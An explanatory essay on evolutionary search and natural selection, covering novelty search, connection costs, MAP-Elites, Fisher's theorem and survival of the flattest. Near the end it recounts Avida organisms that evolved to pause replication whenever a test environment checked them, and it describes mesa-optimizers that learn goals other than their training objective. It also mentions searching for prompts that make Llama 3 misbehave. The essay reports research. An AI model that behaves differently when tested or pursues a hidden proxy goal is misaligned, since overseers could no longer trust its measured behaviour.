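For example, suppose the goal is at (0, 10), behind a wall, and three earlier robots ended in the dead end in front of it, at (0, 8), (0, 7) and (1, 8). With *k* = 3, three possible new robots score as follows.

| End point of the new robot | Distance from goal | Novelty |
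|---|---|---|
| (1, 7), in the dead end | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| (6, 2), on the open route | 10.0 | 64.7 |
| (0, 10), the goal | 0 | 6.0 |

The closeness score ranks the dead end above the open route, and the novelty score reverses that order. The novelty score also ranks the open route above the goal, because it doesn't depend on where the goal is. Once the record holds three robots at (6, 2), a fourth one there scores zero, so the search has to move elsewhere. The goal is used only to end the run, which stops when a robot finishes within five units of it.

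Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each maze with identical NEAT settings. As a control, they also ran NEAT with random scores.

| Reward | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the closeness score. On the hard maze, the closeness score did no better than random selection. The paper gives the closeness score's total as three in one place and four in another, but the comparison holds either way. The random control also shows that ignoring the goal is not enough for a search to do well.

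The failure also wasn't simply due to a lack of variety in the population, because NEAT already preserves diversity. But it does so by protecting networks with unusual structures, and two networks with very different structures can still drive into the same corner.

### How much depends on the behaviour measure

Unlike the closeness score, novelty search rewards difference instead of improvement and uses the robot's full end position instead of a single distance. In a further test, Lehman and Stanley separated these two changes by running novelty search on the hard maze with the closeness score as the description of behaviour, so robots were rewarded for ending at an unusual distance from the goal. This solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

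Both versions now used the same information about each robot, so the improvement from three or four runs to 11 comes from rewarding difference. The evidence for this is modest. The paper reports significance on a one-tailed test, but a two-tailed test of 11 against four gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. The much larger improvement from 11 to 39 came from describing behaviour by position, which the experimenters chose because they knew position matters in a maze.

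Novelty search doesn't need a precise description of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley laid grids of 24 different sizes over the maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Only four of 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 evaluations. With the worst grid, which had 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as with the original measure. The search suffers when the description merges behaviours that lie far apart. Distance from the goal does this when it gives the same value to a robot in the dead end and one on the far side of the wall.

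Removing two outer walls hurt novelty search far more. Robots could then leave the maze, and every slightly different heading through the empty space outside led to a new end point. Novelty search solved this open maze in only five of 100 runs, and search using the closeness score solved it in two, which is not a significant difference. The end point was still just two numbers, but robots could now reach most new end points without learning anything about the maze.

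Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, state that novelty search does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large. Another of Lehman and Stanley's tests seems to contradict this. They described each trial by 400 numbers, recording the robot's position 200 times, and found no significant loss of performance in the enclosed maze. The two findings are compatible if performance depends on how many useless behaviours the search can easily reach. A path through an enclosed maze has many coordinates, but the walls and the limits on the robot's movement rule out most combinations of them. Lehman and Stanley also suggest that NEAT helps because it starts with small networks, which cannot produce very erratic paths.

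So a designer who gives up the closeness score still needs a rule for choosing which candidates breed. That rule must define which differences between candidates count, even though it no longer has to specify where the solution is.

### Walking on two legs

Lehman and Stanley repeated the comparison on a simulated two-legged robot, with 50 runs of each version. The robot had six joint movements to control and only two sensors, which detected whether each foot was touching the ground. The goal was to travel as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. A score for distance can favour a robot that falls a long way forward over one that starts to swing its legs but topples at once.

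The best robots from the novelty runs travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from runs that selected for distance. The furthest any robot travelled was 13.7 metres in the novelty runs and 6.8 metres in the distance runs. More than 40 per cent of the distance runs converged on movements of fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait.

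This comparison isolates the effect of the objective less well than the one in the maze, because the novelty measure used the robot's position at every second of the trial, while the distance score used only the start and end. Lehman and Stanley argue that a distance score could not include the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking. That is a fair defence of the design, but the 1.16-metre gap still reflects the extra information as well as the different kind of reward.

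The novelty runs also ended with much smaller networks in both tasks, averaging 25 connections against 67 on the medium maze and 88 against 273 in walking. The difference in the maze may be partly due to run length, since NEAT keeps adding structure and the closeness runs took three times as long to finish.

Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. It treats a robot that walks 6 metres as different from one that walks 5, but not as better. Lehman and Stanley suggest tuning its best results with an ordinary fitness-based search, or selecting on novelty and fitness together. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different algorithm, novelty alone found solutions fastest, and novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

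### A price on connections

Unlike the maze experiments, which replaced one reward with another, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the original reward and added a second one in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Their networks received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. Performance was the share of all 256 possible images that a network classified correctly.

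The task splits into a left half and a right half, so an engineer would probably build a separate module for each. Clune and colleagues asked when evolution would do the same. They measured modularity with a standard quantity called *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside groups of nodes with the number expected in a random network of the same size. They used the grouping that gives the highest *Q*.

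One set of runs selected for performance alone, and the other also selected for low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The algorithm considered cost in only a quarter of its comparisons so that performance would matter more. Each set had 50 runs, and each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

The median *Q* was 0.18 when the objective was performance alone and 0.42 when it included the cost. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

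The cost also improved performance. The median run with it produced a perfect network, while the median run without it reached 98 per cent, or about five wrong answers in 256. Doncieux's distinction between terms that change the optimum and terms that help the search does not hold here, since the cost did both. Clune and colleagues' map of the best network at each combination of cost and modularity shows the effect on the optimum. Perfect networks exist almost everywhere on the map. With performance as the only objective, they all score equally, so where a run ends among them depends on where it started and which mutations occurred.

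Several controls narrow down the cause:

- A second objective made of random numbers did not have the same effect, so merely having two objectives is not enough.
- Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modular networks.
- Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results.
- Shuffling the positions of the inputs, so that left and right pixels were no longer neighbours, still gave a *Q* of 0.35.
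- On a task that does not split into parts, the cost still raised modularity, though by less.

The last control matters for interpretation. The cost favours sparse networks, which tend to be modular whether or not the task is.

Clune and colleagues then moved networks that performed perfectly on the first task to a related one, deciding whether a pattern appeared on either side. Networks evolved with the connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, and those evolved without it took 65. When the order of the tasks was reversed, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The connection cost still applied after the switch, so these figures combine the benefit of starting with a modular network with any benefit of continued selection for low connection cost.

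A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. Without the cost, networks did not evolve this structure even when the task was hierarchical.

### Goals that alternate

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon produced modular networks by changing the goal during the run. The successive goals combined the same sub-problems in different ways, for example a pattern on the left *and* the right, then a pattern on the left *or* the right. Simulated networks became modular under these modularly varying goals and adapted quickly after each switch, but they did not become modular under a constant goal. Clune and colleagues took the eight-pixel task from this work.

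*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gave a mathematical account of the effect. A toy calculation shows how it can arise. A network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output is *ax* + *by*. The first goal is to output 1 when the inputs are (1, 1), which any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 achieve. A network with *a* = *b* = 0.5 meets this goal perfectly, so no change can improve it. The goal then switches to outputting 1 when the inputs are (1, −1), which requires *a* − *b* = 1. The nearest solution to (0.5, 0.5) is (1, 0). This also satisfies the first goal, so the network can stay there however often the goals alternate, and its output depends on only one input.

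Alternating between the goals did this only because the goals share a structure that the search could find. If the second goal had required an output of 3, the only weights that satisfy both goals would be (2, −1), which use both inputs.

Clune and colleagues compared a connection cost with alternating goals on their own task. The connection cost produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at the best switching rate, and more when the goals changed too slowly. Combining the two produced the most modularity.

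Other models show that varying goals are neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity to evolve. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks faced alternating targets, but modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even in a variant where only half of each network's output affected its fitness in the contest between host and parasite. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes how modularity can evolve without alternating targets when a network must acquire a new pattern of gene activity while keeping an old one, because modules stop the two from interfering. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that modularity rises clearly when selection for a second pattern begins, and rises more in networks with fewer connections.

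The mutation rule can matter as much as the objective. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, all the goals were modular. With the same fitness function, networks became modular when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added one. Multiplication changes weak connections only slightly, so those near zero tend to stay there and most of the population ends up sparse, whereas addition changes weak and strong connections by the same amount. In Clune and colleagues' model, however, a strong bias towards removing connections did not make networks modular, so the objective's influence on network structure varies between models.

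### Asking for a picture again

Picbreeder is a website where visitors evolve images. The site shows 15 images, the visitor picks the ones they like, and the NEAT algorithm alters the small networks that generate them to make the next 15. Anyone can continue from an image someone else published. One chain of visitors evolved a convincing skull in 74 generations, and the images along the way resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

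In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made each of six Picbreeder images the target of an automatic search. The search used the same NEAT software and kind of network as Picbreeder, and scored each candidate on how closely its pixels and the changes between neighbouring pixels matched those of the target. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

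| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Connections, original | Connections, re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley blame the objective. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that scores resemblance discards them, and scoring resemblance more accurately would make it discard them more reliably. They argue that searches that do match the target build it piece by piece, which would explain the bloated networks.

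However, the experiment changed more than the objective. It also increased the population from 15 to 150 and replaced the people with a formula. People can notice symmetry or a face-like shape in an image that matches no target.

A bigger problem is that the target was chosen in hindsight. Picbreeder's visitors found the skull once, when nobody had asked for it, and if they had found something else, that could have been the target. Similarly, shuffling a pack of cards always produces some order, but the next shuffle will almost certainly produce a different one. Woolley and Stanley say that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They take this as evidence that visitors had no special foresight, but it also suggests that any particular complex image is a very unlikely result, with or without an objective. They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement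 is to produce interesting images in general. That may be right, but the 20 runs per target do not test it. A fairer comparison would run an automatic search without a target for the same number of generations and count how many interesting images it produced.

Six of the 20 runs missed even the simplest target, an image from Picbreeder's first generation that needs only five connections. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley fixed the correct network structure and let the search adjust only its five weights. Using the same resemblance score, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in a median of 135 generations, compared with 965 for the successful runs that also had to evolve the structure. The score could therefore lead to this image, and the difficulty came from combining it with a search that kept adding parts to the network.

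### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search discards the performance score. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune describe in their 2015 paper, keeps it but changes which candidates compete. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into cells. After a batch of random candidates, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
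2. Measure the copy's performance and its features.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
4. Put the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy performs better than the occupant.

A tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots. The result is a map of the best design found for each combination of height and weight. Methods of this type are called quality-diversity algorithms.

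Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on the eight-pixel task, using a 512 by 512 grid with connection cost and modularity as its dimensions. They compared it with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected on performance, with random sampling, and with a version of novelty search in which candidates compete on performance against their neighbours. They ran each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites did significantly better than the other three on every measure, including how many cells it filled and how well the candidates in them performed.

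The best network MAP-Elites found also outperformed the best from the algorithm that selected only for performance, which Mouret and Clune call surprising. They attribute this to the task being deceptive and to the map preserving intermediate designs that ordinary selection would discard. The ancestry of the best networks supports this explanation. Most parents came from nearby cells, but lineages often passed through distant parts of the map before reaching their final cell. Mouret and Clune also cite a study in which MAP-Elites found better solutions than a separate search for each cell did, which suggests that progress in one cell helps the others.

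The paper describes itself as a preliminary draft and says that all the experiments were to be redone. MAP-Elites also replaces the whole scheme of selection and survival, so comparing it with the ordinary algorithm does not isolate the effect of any one part. Still, the same fitness function led to different results depending on which candidates had to compete with each other.

MAP-Elites is useful when a designer doesn't know how much of something a design should have. In earlier work on simulated soft robots, Clune and others wanted designs that used a stiff, bone-like material, but evolution rarely included it. A fitness bonus for bone might have produced robots with far too much of it. If the amount of bone is a feature, MAP-Elites keeps the best robot found at each level, and the designer can choose among them afterwards.

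The choice of features still shapes the result, and the number of features is limited. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten divisions each, two features give 100 cells and eight give 100 million, more than most searches could fill. They instead divide the space into a fixed number of regions, however many features there are. This keeps the archive manageable, but each region then covers a wider range of designs.

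MAP-Elites has since spread well beyond robotics. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page about these methods, lists its use in AlphaEvolve, Google's 2025 system for evolving programs with language models, and in Meta's work on Llama 3, which used it to search for prompts that make the model misbehave. These projects show that engineers find the method useful, but they do not by themselves show how much keeping diverse candidates contributed, because the results also depend on the language model, the evaluator and a lot of computing.

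### From small tasks to large ones

Controlled comparisons need many repeated runs, which are practical only when each evaluation is fast. Clune and colleagues' networks took 0.0013 seconds each to test, so the about 25 million tested in a single run required roughly nine hours of computing. At an hour per test, as in Whitley's example, the same run would take more than 2,800 years.

The researchers also chose tasks that would reveal the effect. Lehman and Stanley, for example, designed their maze to be deceptive. Their result shows that selecting on a sensible-looking score can do as badly as chance, but not how often this happens in engineering problems. They say that novelty search is not generally better than selection on an objective, and that it may be unsuitable for pattern classification, where almost nothing limits how a classifier can behave.

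Larger tasks could either strengthen or weaken the findings. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less information its score gives about how to reach it. If so, experiments in small mazes understate the problem. But ambitious tasks usually allow many more behaviours, and novelty search can quickly lose its advantage when most of them are useless, as it did in the open maze.

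These findings have been repeated in other settings, which gives some reassurance. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search also beat a conventional objective in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Clune and colleagues obtained similar results on two logic tasks, and report that another group found the same effect of connection costs in computer chip design. But all of these are computer models in which someone chose the goal, the costs and the mutations.

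Researchers have also studied the effect of varying goals in living organisms. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* compared bacteria from different habitats, and Clune and colleagues cite it as evidence that networks are more modular where the environment changes more often. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later re-examined the link. Bacterial species differ in many ways besides habitat variability, so a correlation between that variability and modularity is much weaker evidence of cause than a simulation in which the experimenter changes one reward and reruns the search.

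## How natural selection differs from a written fitness function

In an evolutionary algorithm, someone writes the fitness function before the search starts, and the program uses the scores to decide which candidates reproduce. Moths and bacteria reproduce or fail to without being scored, and biologists calculate their fitness from the result. This difference undermines the common idea that natural selection maximises fitness. Selection can lower a population's average fitness, and it can favour a slow replicator over a fast one. The difference also matters for an argument in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue their designers' goals, because the argument treats human evolution as a search that missed its objective.

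### Fitness as a measure of selection

In the simplest definition, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala gives the example of peppered moths in a sooty city. If light moths have 300 offspring each and 1 per cent survive to breed, their fitness is 3. A gene for dark colour raises survival to 1.33 per cent, so dark moths have a fitness of 4. If the two types start in equal numbers, dark moths make up 88 per cent of the population after seven generations.

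Birds ate more of the light moths. The numbers 3 and 4 summarise that outcome, and nobody used them to choose the survivors. When pollution fell, light moths again left more offspring than dark ones. The colour that selection favoured changed twice, but the definition of fitness stayed the same.

Sotala then imagines someone who breeds moths to be lighter. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the light version of a colour gene, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the 120 light copies become 5,400, or 45 for each original copy, which is the light version's fitness. The 80 dark copies become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder selected for lightness without needing either fitness value, and the values only measure how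 strongly those choices favoured the light version.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four biological definitions, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Some philosophers define fitness as a property distinct from actual reproductive success, as Jeler describes in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*. On this view, if lightning kills one of two identical moths, both had the same fitness even though only one left offspring. But fitness in this sense is still a tendency that arises from the moth and its surroundings, not a rule that someone wrote beforehand and could have written differently.

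Chance also limits which differences natural selection can act on. A tournament between two candidates with exact written scores picks the higher one even if they differ only in the sixth decimal place. In nature, a slightly fitter individual may easily die young. In a standard model with *N* individuals and one copy of each gene, a single new variant that raises fitness by a fraction *s* eventually takes over with a probability of about

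(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

A small advantage matters much more in a large population than in a small one. A variant with no effect takes over a population of size *N* with probability 1/*N*. If a useful variant has an advantage *s* of 0.0001, its chance of taking over a population of 1,000 is 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent for a variant with no effect. In a population of a million, the useful variant is about 200 times as likely to take over as one with no effect.

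### Programs that compete without a score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways of running evolution on a computer. One resembles horse breeding, with a fitness function in place of the breeder's judgement. This category includes novelty search, because it also scores every candidate.

In the other, open-ended approach, programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time or storage space. Those that manage to copy themselves leave descendants, and no formula ranks them. Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution rather than to solve engineering problems.

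Thomas Ray's Tierra, from around 1990, is the classic example. Ray wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions and let its descendants fill the computer's memory. When space ran out, a routine called the reaper deleted mainly the oldest programs. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved. They lacked copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Ray had written no reward for being short or parasitic, but a shorter program took less time to copy.

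Avida is a later platform of the same type. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes each Avida organism as a loop of simple instructions with its own virtual processor, living in a cell of a grid whose edges join up. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) used a version with 28 possible instructions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*.

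Avida can also include written objectives. Experimenters can give organisms extra processor time for performing certain tasks, which lets those organisms copy themselves faster. This resembles a term in a fitness function, but it acts only through reproduction, so an organism that performs every task but has broken copying code leaves no descendants.

### Fisher's theorem

The best-known basis for the idea that selection maximises fitness is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem relates the gain in average fitness to the variation in fitness that selection can act on.

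The simplest case has several types that breed true. Let type *i* have share *pᵢ* of the population and fitness *wᵢ*, and let *w̄* be the average fitness. After one generation, the type's share is *pᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*. If the fitness of each type stays the same, the new average is Σ*pᵢwᵢ*²/*w̄*, and the gain is

Σ*pᵢwᵢ*²/*w̄* − *w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄*

Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness cannot fall under these conditions. In a sexual population, offspring do not inherit whole combinations of genes, so the relevant variance is the additive part, which comes from summing the effects of single genes.

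Sotala's breeder example provides a check. The chance of being allowed to breed is 1 for moths with two light copies, 0.75 for those with one and 0.5 for those with none. Each light copy adds 0.25 to the chance, so all the variance is additive. The average chance is 0.80 and the variance is 0.03, so the predicted gain is 0.03/0.80, or 0.0375. If the chosen moths mate at random and the breeder keeps the same standard, the average in the next generation is 0.8375, as predicted.

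This calculation assumes fixed fitness values. According to a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick that Sotala cites, the average fitness of species should rise by a few per cent per generation if nothing else changed. In practice, changing environments, harmful mutations and other factors continually offset those gains. Fitness values are usually fixed in an evolutionary algorithm, where the same wing gets the same score in every generation. The simple formula therefore describes proportional selection in a genetic algorithm, before crossover and mutation, better than it describes most natural populations.

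### When fitness depends on the other organisms

Average fitness can fall even when the climate is constant and there are no mutations, because one organism's success may depend on what the others do. Suppose individuals meet at random in pairs, and each meeting determines how many offspring they leave. Two cooperators leave 3 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Two defectors leave 1 each.

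If a share *x* of the population are defectors, then

cooperator's fitness = 3(1 − *x*)

defector's fitness = 5 − 4*x*

average fitness = 3 − *x* − *x*²

The defector's advantage is 2 − *x*, which is always positive, so defectors spread from any starting share. As they do, the average falls from 3 to 1. Starting with 1 per cent defectors:

| Generation | Defectors | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Average fitness |
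|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 42% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 97% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Selection favours the fitter type in every generation, yet average fitness falls each time. Between generations 8 and 9, for example, the share of defectors rises from 42 to 58 per cent. If each type had kept its old fitness, the average would have risen from 2.40 to 2.66. But everyone now meets more defectors, so the average falls to 2.08.

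George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's theorem covers only the gain that selection produces while everything else stays fixed, and that Fisher counted changes in other organisms as changes in the environment. Read this way, the theorem holds for the cooperators and defectors but does not predict whether their average fitness will rise.

Futuyma and Kirkpatrick give two biological examples, which Sotala retells. In the first, bushes that grow a trunk shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. Once every bush has become a tree, they all shade each other and put energy into trunks that could have gone into fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

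The other example never settles. When bacteria that make a poison and its antidote are rare, they kill their competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote replace them. Without the poison, making the antidote also wastes energy, so bacteria that make neither take over, but they have no defence and poison-makers can invade again. A search that scores each candidate separately and always keeps the best one could not cycle like this.

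### Do organisms act as if they maximise fitness?

Many biologists make a different claim, about individuals rather than averages. The version for social behaviour uses inclusive fitness, an idea from William Hamilton that counts an organism's own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of others that carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping another individual if

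*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper in offspring, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays if it gives a sibling more than two. Birch and Okasha (2015) explain that biologists now intend *r* to cover any relevant genetic similarity, whether or not it comes from shared ancestry.

The game above can have the opposite result, with the same payoffs, if individuals meet their own type often enough. Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability *r* and a random member of the population otherwise. If *r* is above 1/2, cooperators do better than defectors whatever the mix of the two, and selection raises the average payoff to 3 instead of lowering it to 1.

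In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) presents what he calls the first fully explicit argument that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. He formalises this idea using optimisation programs, which specify an individual's options and the quantity it would maximise by choosing the best one. Mathematicians often formalise it instead as a claim that some quantity must rise whenever a population evolves, but Grafen does not make that claim.

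The average fitness of the defectors' population has fallen by two-thirds, yet each defector acts as if to maximise its own number of offspring, given what the others do. None could do better by cooperating, because a cooperator among defectors earns nothing.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha have questioned whether arguments like Grafen's establish a general principle of maximisation. Genetics provides one reason for doubt. Suppose people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have a fitness of 1 because it protects them from malaria, people with no copy have 0.9, and people with two copies have 0.2. The population settles where one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle version. Only about 20 per cent of people then have the fittest combination, and about 79 per cent have no sickle copy. Selection cannot give everyone the fittest combination, because when both parents have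 one sickle copy, on average half their children inherit either none or two.

Inclusive fitness also depends on circumstances that earlier generations created and individuals cannot control, such as how many relatives live nearby. This generally makes it hard to treat each individual as maximising its own inclusive fitness, although the problem becomes negligible when selection is weak. Grafen's claim seems reasonable for many behaviours that have had time to settle, but it does not guarantee where a particular population ends up.

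### Survival of the flattest

Even a reliable measurement of how fast each organism replicates may not predict which one eventually wins. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida to evolve two populations from each of 40 ancestors. Conditions were identical except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

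The experimenters then made the organisms in each of those 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, raising the mutation rate eventually made the slower replicator win. The slower organisms were on lower but flatter parts of the fitness landscape, where mutations did less harm.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a fast organism makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1, and each mutation has an 80 per cent chance of killing a copy of the fast organism and a 40 per cent chance of killing a copy of the slow one. If each copy has *U* new mutations on average, the fast organism leaves 1.5e^(−0.8*U*) working copies and the slow one leaves e^(−0.4*U*).

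| Mutations per copy | Fast organism | Slow organism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The two organisms do equally well when *U* is about 1.01, and the slow one wins at higher values. An evolution strategy that climbs a smoothed objective favours broad peaks for a similar reason, but its designer chooses the size of the random changes.

Comas and colleagues reran the competitions between the 12 pairs and got the same result under the original conditions. Wilke and colleagues had fixed the order of priority in which organisms first reached the processor for all competitions between the same pair. When Comas and colleagues instead drew a new random order for each competition, the average mutation rate at which the slow organism began to win rose from 1.39 to 2.05. In one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern. So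 a slower organism on a flatter fitness peak can beat a faster one, but the mutation rate at which it does so depends partly on an arbitrary starting condition.

Comas and colleagues doubted that the result applies to natural viruses, because RNA viruses usually have about one mutation per copy or fewer, which is below most of the critical rates they found. The paper on fluctuating environments reports that other researchers have since extended the experiments to phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The effect also has some support outside Avida. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of lethal mutations fell as the networks evolved at a high mutation rate, which the paper interprets as survival of the flattest.

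### Why sex can favour good mixers

Sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes, which is puzzling if its role is to increase a population's fitness. *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2008) proposes that sex helps to select genes that work well in many combinations, a property called mixability.

Take two genes, A and B, with three versions each. The table gives the fitness of every combination.

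| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.13 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Without sex, offspring inherit each combination intact. A1B1 has the highest fitness, so it takes over. If sex instead completely reshuffles the two genes every generation, and all versions start out equally common, A1 is paired with B1 only a third of the time at first. Its average fitness is then 0.90, compared with 1.13 for A2, so A2 spreads. The table is symmetrical, so B2 spreads too. As A2 and B2 become common, A1 is paired with B1 even less often, and the population converges to A2B2, with a fitness of 1.4 instead of A1B1's 1.5.

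The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex* (2010) shows the same reversal in the team's simulations. An especially fit combination came to dominate the asexual population as the good mixers gradually disappeared, whereas the good mixers prevailed in the sexual population. Livnat and colleagues found numerically that sex favours mixability very robustly. They think earlier theory missed this effect because it arises while the population is still changing. A later letter, *An analytical contrast between fitness maximization and selection for mixability*, derives the result mathematically in a simple case.

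Mixability is one of several theories of sex. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* lists rivals, including theories based on parasites and on harmful mutations. The table applies equally to a genetic algorithm with a written fitness function. Adding thorough crossover would change the winner from A1B1 to A2B2 without changing the scores, though elitism would still keep a copy of A1B1 once it appeared.

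### A test that organisms evolved to pass

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once added a written rule to its open-ended selection, and the population evolved to evade it. Lehman and colleagues report his account. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust against harmful mutations, but in his setup they could also evolve to perform tasks that sped up their replication. To exclude that effect, he made Avida pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

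Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Evolution had produced mutants that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement. These mutants then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the main environment. Replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main environment. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the run and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

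The organisms could pass the test without understanding it, because any mutation that lowered the measured replication rate without lowering the real one survived the rule and then spread by ordinary reproduction. Ofria's last fix worked because it applied the rule to replication in the population itself, so organisms could no longer get a low reading while replicating quickly. This is one researcher's account of one series of runs, but it shows that a population can exploit a measurement even when the experimenter has written no score for it to maximise.

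### The analogy between evolution and AI training

Some AI researchers treat human evolution as a warning about training AI systems. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe training as a search for a model that scores well on a base objective written by programmers. The resulting model may itself search among possible plans and pick those that do well by its own criterion, which the programmers did not write. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and its criterion a mesa-objective.

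In one toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either gives a perfect score in training. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to seek red will still navigate well, but it will go to the red objects instead of the doors.

In the analogy, evolution is the outer search and genetic fitness is its objective. Evolution produced human brains, which plan and pursue goals of their own. People mostly do not care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They present it as evocative and, to some extent, as an existence proof that a search can produce an optimiser with aims that differ from the search's objective.

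Eliezer Yudkowsky develops the comparison further in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay that asks why evolution gave humans any motive besides genetic fitness, when human brains can work out how actions lead to descendants. A large part of the answer is that this ability came late. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century, so selection could only favour motives such as hunger, lust and affection for children, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. In a later essay that Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky argues that technology, including contraception, then arrived too quickly for selection to respond. He and Nate Soares repeat the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

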